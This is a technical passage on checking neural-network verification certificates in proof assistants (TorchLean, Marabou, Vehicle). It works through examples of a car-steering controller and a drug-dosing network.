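TorchLean has a certificate format for α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses α-CROWN's linear bounds and splits on neuron phases when those bounds are too loose. For each node of the operator graph, the certificate contains an interval, a lower and an upper affine bound, and the α values. It can also list neurons that the verifier fixed as active or inactive.

George and colleagues check such a certificate by replaying it. Lean recomputes each node's bounds from those of its parents and accepts the certificate only if the recomputed bounds match the ones it contains. For the example network, the correct upper bound is y ≤ 1 − 3·x1. If a certificate contained y ≤ 0.5, Lean would reject it.

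According to TorchLean's *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)*, Lean checks that a fixed neuron's phase is consistent with its interval, then uses slope 1 if the neuron is listed as active and slope 0 if it is listed as inactive. The theorem assumes those intervals are correct. On the whole input box, z2 ranges from −1 to 1, so the neuron can be in either phase. An interval of [0, 1] is correct only in the active half of a split, so a complete proof also needs a certificate for the inactive half.

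TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* states a theorem that accepted bounds are true for any step function whose rules have been proved sound. Plain CROWN, α-CROWN and α,β-CROWN can therefore share this theorem, but each needs its own proof that its rules are sound.

For full branch-and-bound runs, TorchLean also accepts a simpler certificate that lists the final subregions, or leaves, of the search. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, Lean checks that the boxes nest correctly and that each leaf satisfies the stated rule for discarding it, but the numerical bounds come from α,β-CROWN and are unverified unless a separate check recomputes them. For example, a record that gives the false bound y ≤ 0 for a leaf covering the whole input box would still be well formed. Lean's checks can detect a garbled file or an inconsistent search, but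 not a bug in the bounds, such as the pooling error in auto_LiRPA described in the first section.

George and colleagues demonstrate replay on a small classifier for 8-by-8 images of digits. The classifier labels 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of the 360, the Lean checker certifies that changing each input value by up to 0.02 cannot alter the answer. Each check takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

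The classifier is a single linear layer from 64 inputs to 10 scores, with no ReLUs to relax or split. One could therefore calculate the worst change in the difference between two scores directly from the weights, as for the compass network. The experiment shows that Lean can import certificates from an outside program and check them with little computation, but it doesn't test the difficult parts of α,β-CROWN.

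### Smaller certificates and shared formats

A certificate grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes certifying a smaller, abstract network instead and proving that its guarantee carries over to the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows how to remove lemmas from a finished certificate when the final contradictions don't depend on them. This shrinks the certificates by 37% to 82% and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. With such reductions in size, more certificates would fit under a limit like Imandra's 5 MB.

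Proofs can also speed up the search that produces them. In the example, the vector for the inactive case does not use the first neuron's phase. A verifier that had already split on the first neuron could therefore refute "the second neuron is inactive" once and reuse the result in both branches. Isac and colleagues suggested learning from proofs in this way in 2022, and *PICID* (2025), a verifier based on Marabou, implements it.

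PICID also writes its proofs in Alethe, a general proof format used by SMT solvers, so several existing checkers can read them. Isabelle can already replay Alethe proofs from some SMT solvers through its kernel. If it can handle proofs as long as PICID's, this is one of the more promising ways to get a kernel-checked theorem about a network.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (NeurIPS 2025) defines a proof format meant for many verifiers. Each proof is a tree of activation patterns, which record the neurons that each case fixes as active or inactive. Most complete verifiers split on neurons, whatever they do between splits, and existing tools can produce the format efficiently. The paper includes a correctness proof for the checking algorithm and reports that the checker is much faster than earlier ones.

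Certificate formats also differ in how they treat rounding. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver design that writes constraints as A·x ≤ b. Its checker requires a non-negative vector λ of exact fractions with λᵀ·A = 0 and λᵀ·b < 0. The variables must cancel exactly, so a vector with a small rounding error fails, and the solver has to repair its floating-point vectors before submitting them. Marabou's format can instead use the variables' bounds to compensate for the error.

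The same design has certificates for bounds as well as contradictions, and a rule for merging bounds from different cases. In the example, y is at most 0 in the inactive case and at most 1 in the active case, so y ≤ 1 holds for the whole query. Later parts of the search can use this bound as a lemma.

CROWN's bounds also fit this scheme because they are sums of multiplied inequalities. Adding twice the inequality f2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2 to the combination given by (−1, 1, 1, 1, 0) yields 1 − 3·x1 − y − aux1, which is at most −0.5 when y ≥ 1.5. This refutes the example query without a split. NY, a verifier released in 2026, produces certificates of this kind with exact fractions as multipliers. According to its documentation, a separate kernel checker called Clean replays them, and the project includes a Lean proof layer. Its competition mode turns certificates off to solve more queries in the time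 allowed, which suggests that they still add noticeable time.

Coq, Lean and Isabelle don't yet have a verified checker for whole Marabou trees like Imandra's. Desmartin and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to writing one, and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs has contained a proof of the Farkas lemma since 2019. Coq's `lra` and Lean's `linarith` already use the same basic technique. Either tactic could prove both cases of the example instantly, but a tree with thirteen thousand leaves, each with hundreds of variables, would need a verified checker that runs as compiled code.

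All of these certificates are for yes-or-no answers. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) expects newer solvers that give probabilistic guarantees to raise the same problem of trust. Their certificates would need a prover with a strong probability theory library, and Komendantskaya suggests Coq's Mathematical Components.

### From an accepted certificate to the network

An accepted Marabou certificate proves that a particular list of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints has no solution. Marabou itself produces that list as part of the certificate, so if it misread a weight in the ONNX file, the checker would accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

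Wrong bounds on hidden neurons create a less obvious risk, because they can lead a sound checker to accept a certificate for a false property. Suppose a bug in the interval propagation gave f2 an upper bound of 0.9 instead of 1, and the property to prove was y < 0.95. The property is false, since y is 1 at (0, 1), but f2 is also 1 there, so the wrong bound excludes the counterexample. In the active case, the vector (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1) gives f2 − 3·x1 − y − aux1 + aux2, which is at most 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05. The inactive case is easy to refute, as before. A sound checker would accept this certificate because the query as written has no solution. In the work by Isac and colleagues, the recorded proof did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which can tighten bounds before the search begins.

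To close this gap, one needs a second theorem, about the encoding. For the example, it would be:

if x1 and x2 are in [0, 1] and f(x1, x2) ≥ 1.5, then the query has a solution.

The obvious candidate for the solution is the values that the network computes at (x1, x2). These satisfy the equations and the ReLU constraints by definition, and a verified interval procedure like those in the previous section can show that they lie within the stated bounds. Since the checker's theorem rules out a solution, f(x1, x2) must be below 1.5 at every point of the box. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their soundness theorem in this direction and eventually connect it to a specification language through a verified compiler.

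TorchLean needs less of this, because its certificates refer to an operator graph that Lean already has. The intended theorem is

checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true implies Φ(⟦G⟧),

where C is the certificate and Φ is the property. Its conclusion is directly about the graph's denotation, not about a separate list of constraints. Somebody still has to establish that G is the right graph.

Both theorems use exact real arithmetic. A bare UNSAT answer for y ≥ 1.5 leaves no allowance for rounding, but the contradiction vectors can supply one. In both cases of the example, y has the coefficient −1, and the largest values are −1.5 and −0.5. Lowering the threshold for y by less than 0.5 would leave both negative, so the same certificate also proves that y never exceeds 1, which is the real-valued bound needed for the earlier rounding analysis of the example network.

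## Using a verified network inside a proof about a larger system

A verified bound can guarantee that a steering network's output stays within limits. A proof that the car stays on the road must also account for the wind, the sensors, the car's motion and the software around the network. A typical verification query covers one evaluation of the network, but a controller runs the network thousands of times, and each output affects the next input.

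### Why the proof needs induction

Reachability tools such as CORA and JuliaReach analyse a network together with its surroundings. They compute a set containing every state the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the tools' safety proofs rarely cover more than a few hundred steps, and performance drops quickly as the number of steps or the complexity of the system grows.

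A proof by induction covers all future steps at once. It requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proof assistants are well suited to such proofs because the user can choose the invariant, and libraries supply the mathematics for the physical model.

Let N be the network, S the software around it, W the model of the physical world and Φ the safety property. Daggitt and colleagues split the proof of Φ(W(S(N))) into two parts:

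- ψ(N): the network has some simpler property ψ.
- For every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

An automated verifier proves that the network meets a specification, and a person uses a proof assistant to prove that the larger system is correct if the network meets that specification. The second proof doesn't mention the network's weights, so after retraining only the first has to be redone.

### Keeping a car on the road

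The paper *Vehicle* demonstrated this method in 2022 on a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore had posed in 1990 for an ordinary steering program. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. Its state consists of the wind speed w, its distance p from the centre line, its sideways velocity v and the last sensor reading r, all initially 0. In each time step:

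1. The wind changes by d, so w' = w + d.
2. The car moves to p' = p + v + w'.
3. The sensor reads r' = p' + e', where e' is its error.
4. The controller adjusts the velocity to v' = v + N(r', r).

The theorem is that if d is always between −1 and 1 and the sensor error is always between −0.25 and 0.25, then |p| ≤ 3 after any number of steps. For the proof, the network needs this property:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

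The network had three dense layers and over 20,000 nodes. Negating the property gives two queries, because N(x, y) + 2x − y could be too low or too high. Marabou returned UNSAT for both in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

The rest is an induction in Agda over the list of wind changes and sensor errors. One invariant that works is |p + v + w| < 2, together with |p| ≤ 3 and a sensor error of at most 0.25. The sum p + v + w is where the car will be after the next step if the wind doesn't change. One step preserves the invariant for these reasons:

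- **Position:** p' is p + v + w + d, so |p'| is below 2 + 1 = 3 and the car is still on the road.
- **Readings:** p and p' are both within 3 of the centre, so r and r' are within 3.25 and the network's property applies. It gives N(r', r) = r − 2r' + δ for some δ with |δ| < 1.25.
- **The sum:** since v + w' = p' − p, the new sum is 2p' − p + N(r', r). Writing e for the previous sensor error, this simplifies to e − 2e' + δ, whose absolute value is below 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2.

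The wind speed can increase by 1 at every step, and the car's velocity then has to grow to compensate. Both can therefore become arbitrarily large, so no finite box contains all the reachable states. The invariant still works because it limits only the sum of the position, velocity and wind speed.

The 2022 paper states that the network is far larger than the task requires. The function N(x, y) = y − 2x satisfies the property with δ = 0 and needs no hidden neurons.

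The theorem also allows controllers that leave the car off centre. For example, N(x, y) = y − 2x + 1 satisfies the property, but in a steady wind with a perfect sensor the car settles one metre from the centre line. A proof in Imandra's documentation shows that, with a non-neural controller, the car returns to the centre line once the wind has been constant for at least four sampling intervals. Proving the same for a neural controller would require a stronger ψ.

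### One specification for several tools

Vehicle, the tool that the 2022 paper introduced, has its own language for specifications. Slightly shortened, the one for the car is:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

safeInput x  = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25
safeOutput x = -1.25 < controller x ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - (x ! 1) < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
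```

Here `x ! i` is entry i of x. The types include sizes, so the compiler rejects a specification that refers to a third input. The specification contains only the network's type. The user supplies the network itself as an ONNX file, which Vehicle checks against that type. This file is the only copy of the network, so nobody has to keep a second copy in the proof assistant up to date.

Vehicle compiles the specification into a loss function for training, queries for a verifier and definitions for a proof assistant. Without such a tool, a user would have to write the property in three languages and compare the versions by eye.

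Vehicle has one type for truth values, which complicates translation to a proof assistant. Agda and Coq distinguish Booleans, which a program can compute, from propositions, which need a proof. The condition of an `if` must be a Boolean, while a claim about every input of an opaque network can only be a proposition. Vehicle's type checker determines which is needed in each place and produces two versions of any helper function used in both roles.

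### An opaque network in the proof assistant

For the car, the central part of the generated Agda file is:

```
postulate controller : InputVector → OutputVector

abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
  safe = checkSpecification record { cache = "..." }
```

`controller` is a postulate, which has a type but no definition, so a proof can mention it but cannot evaluate it. `checkSpecification` is a macro, a program that Agda runs while checking the file. It calls Vehicle, which looks up Marabou's earlier result in a cache instead of running the verifier again. The cache also contains a hash of the network's ONNX file, a short code that changes if the file does. If somebody retrains the network, the new file's hash doesn't match the cached one and the check fails.

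This protection has gaps. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* warns that Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the file or when the file's contents change, so it can miss a new network within one session. According to the 2022 paper, Vehicle would also not detect an edit to the statement of `safe`, such as replacing 1.25 with 0.25, because an Agda macro cannot find out which file it is running in.

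Vehicle now supports four provers:

| Prover | Network | Verified property | Notices a changed network file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | postulate | result of the macro | yes, when it runs the macro |
| Coq | parameter | axiom, or a lemma that a tactic checks against the cache | only with the cache option |
| Isabelle/HOL | fixed parameter of a locale | assumption of the locale | no |
| Imandra | opaque function | axiom | no |

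Lean is not among them. In *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) says adding a prover takes about 800 lines of Haskell and 200 lines in the prover itself.

Isabelle's locales limit the effects of a contradiction better than global axioms do. If a specification contained requirements that no function can meet, a false UNSAT answer would add a contradiction to Coq, and every statement would become provable. In Isabelle, the contradiction would affect only theorems inside the locale. A false UNSAT answer about the car does not make Coq inconsistent, because the function y − 2x has the property and the opaque function could be y − 2x, but the theorem then doesn't apply to the real network.

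### Metres and normalised numbers

The 2025 version of *Vehicle* has the same road, theorem and limits on wind and sensor error, but the network's input is different. Networks learn best from numbers in a standard range, so the car's software converts a reading x between −4 and 4 metres to u = (x + 4)/8, which lies between 0 and 1.

People still write the property in metres, but Marabou needs it in normalised numbers. Let u0 and u1 be the normalised current and previous readings. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the first bad case becomes

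N + 16·u0 − 8·u1 ≤ 2.75.

An engineer can judge whether 3.25 metres is the right limit, but would struggle to review this inequality. Proofs about the network use normalised numbers, while proofs about the rest of the system use physical units. The 2025 paper uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to link them. In Vehicle, the user includes the conversion in the specification, and the compiler rewrites the query and translates any counterexample back into metres.

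Discrete inputs are harder to handle. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that is either "yes", encoded as 0, or "no", encoded as 1. Verifiers usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, because treating the values as separate cases takes a lot of computation. An UNSAT result still holds for both values, but the verifier may return a meaningless counterexample at 0.97.

The paper describes the car's environment as stochastic, but the theorem contains no probabilities. It covers every sequence of wind changes and sensor errors within the limits. It guarantees nothing after a gust changes the wind speed by more than 1, which would eventually happen under many common models of random noise.

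The conversion in the specification must also match the one in the car. Suppose the network computes exactly y − 2x when given correctly normalised inputs, but the car's software uses (x + 5)/10. The controller then returns 0.8y − 1.6x. With readings of x = 3.25 and y = −3.25, N(x, y) + 2x − y is 1.95, which is above 1.25. The theorem doesn't apply to this car, even though Marabou's answer is correct, the hashes match and Agda accepts the proof.

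### Safe doses of a drug

Daggitt and colleagues apply the method to a continuous system in Coq, a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. The concentration in the blood at time t after a single dose D is

C(D, t) = D·ka / (Vd·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)),

where ka and ke are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and Vd is the volume of blood. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) and then falls. The proof assumes that doses are at least this far apart, so when a new dose arrives, the contribution of every earlier one is already falling. The total therefore can't exceed the current concentration plus the new dose's peak. The property ψ is that this sum never exceeds the safe limit, and induction over the doses extends the guarantee to all times.

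With the values in the paper's generated file (ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5, Vd = 10 and a limit of 30), each unit of the drug adds at most about 0.0415 to the concentration. At a concentration of 20, the network may therefore give at most about 241 units. Marabou cannot handle exponentials, so the specification replaces the two exponentials at the peak with fractions slightly above and below them, and a Coq proof shows that these bounds are correct.

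The whole Coq proof has about 1,200 lines, and Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first of its kind for a continuous system in a general-purpose proof assistant. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons. They trained it as a demonstration that the specification can be met. The theorem rules out only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it.

### What remains to be trusted

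In all these proofs, the verifier's answer is an assumption, so any of the verifier bugs described earlier could invalidate the result. Users must also trust Vehicle's compiler. The developers have proved in Agda that its translations into queries and loss functions are sound, but they have not proved this for its translation into proof assistants. Daggitt and colleagues give a short written argument for the main stage of that translation and consider the risk of a mismatch low because the specification language is small.

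The paper's appendix suggests more caution. In the generated Agda and Imandra files, the car's conversion is (x + 4)/8. The Coq file, as printed, has x + 4/8, which Coq reads as x + 0.5. At 3.25 metres, the network would receive 3.75 instead of 0.90625, far outside the range that Marabou checked. Coq would still accept the safety proof, because it depends only on the assumed property. This may be a printing error, but the method would not detect such a mistake in the actual file.

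The drug example has a smaller mismatch. Because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, the exported file replaces ψ with several properties. One allows any dose below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and another requires every dose to be positive. At a concentration of exactly 30, any positive dose exceeds the limit, by up to 0.00004, so the exported properties don't imply the condition in the Coq theorem. The mismatch is medically irrelevant, and it would show up if someone tried to derive the condition from the properties in Coq.

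Vehicle also treats networks as functions on the real numbers. The car's invariant uses the full width of the road, so it leaves no margin for rounding error. A user could create one by verifying the network with 1.24 instead of 1.25, which would allow a total rounding error of 0.01 in its output.

### Proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code

In 2025, Komendantskaya proposed a neuro-symbolic version of proof-carrying code, George Necula's older idea that a program should come with a proof its recipient can check. It would combine ordinary code, a network and the conversions between them with three proofs: that the network has the required property on normalised inputs, that this implies the property in physical units, and that the whole program is then safe.

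In April 2025, Vehicle connected only Marabou and Agda, and it has since gained three more provers. Imandra has a verified checker for Marabou's certificates, but Vehicle doesn't use it yet. Daggitt and colleagues expect the integration to be straightforward. In Isabelle, someone could define a concrete network and use a certificate to prove the locale's assumption about it. Every theorem in the locale would then apply to that network, but the weights would have to be in Isabelle, which Vehicle was designed to avoid.

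Nonlinear properties are another obstacle. In Komendantskaya's example, a car approaching another at relative speed v with braking power B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a collision, or 10 metres at 10 m/s if B is 5 m/s². Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so it cannot take this condition directly. Vehicle's language can express such properties, but existing nonlinear solvers don't yet support the standard query format.

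### Opaque networks or explicit weights

The alternative is to define every weight in the prover, as in the Isabelle and Coq models. Daggitt argues that this is impractical because a prover may crash on a network with tens of millions of parameters, and because PyTorch has more than 3,500 operators. No prover can train networks with industrial libraries either, and anything built for one prover would be useless in the others. The 2025 *Vehicle* paper reports that the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. The car's network had over 20,000 nodes, but Agda never had to represent them.

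The drawback is that the controller is opaque in Agda, which can't evaluate it even at (0, 0), so the simplest test for import errors is unavailable. Every new property requires another run of the verifier. George and colleagues take the opposite approach in TorchLean, where execution, differentiation and verification all refer to the same model in Lean.

Daggitt and colleagues say they know of no practical case in which a proof about a larger system needs the network's internal structure. That is plausible for the induction, which uses only ψ. But checking a certificate requires the weights, because without them nothing connects the certificate to the network.

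The argument from scale is fairly weak for small controllers. The drug network has about 9,000 parameters, few enough to write into a prover, and it uses about seven operations, a tiny fraction of those in PyTorch. A user could define the network explicitly, check a certificate for ψ and keep the Coq proof about doses unchanged. For networks with millions of parameters, an opaque function with an assumed property is still the practical choice.
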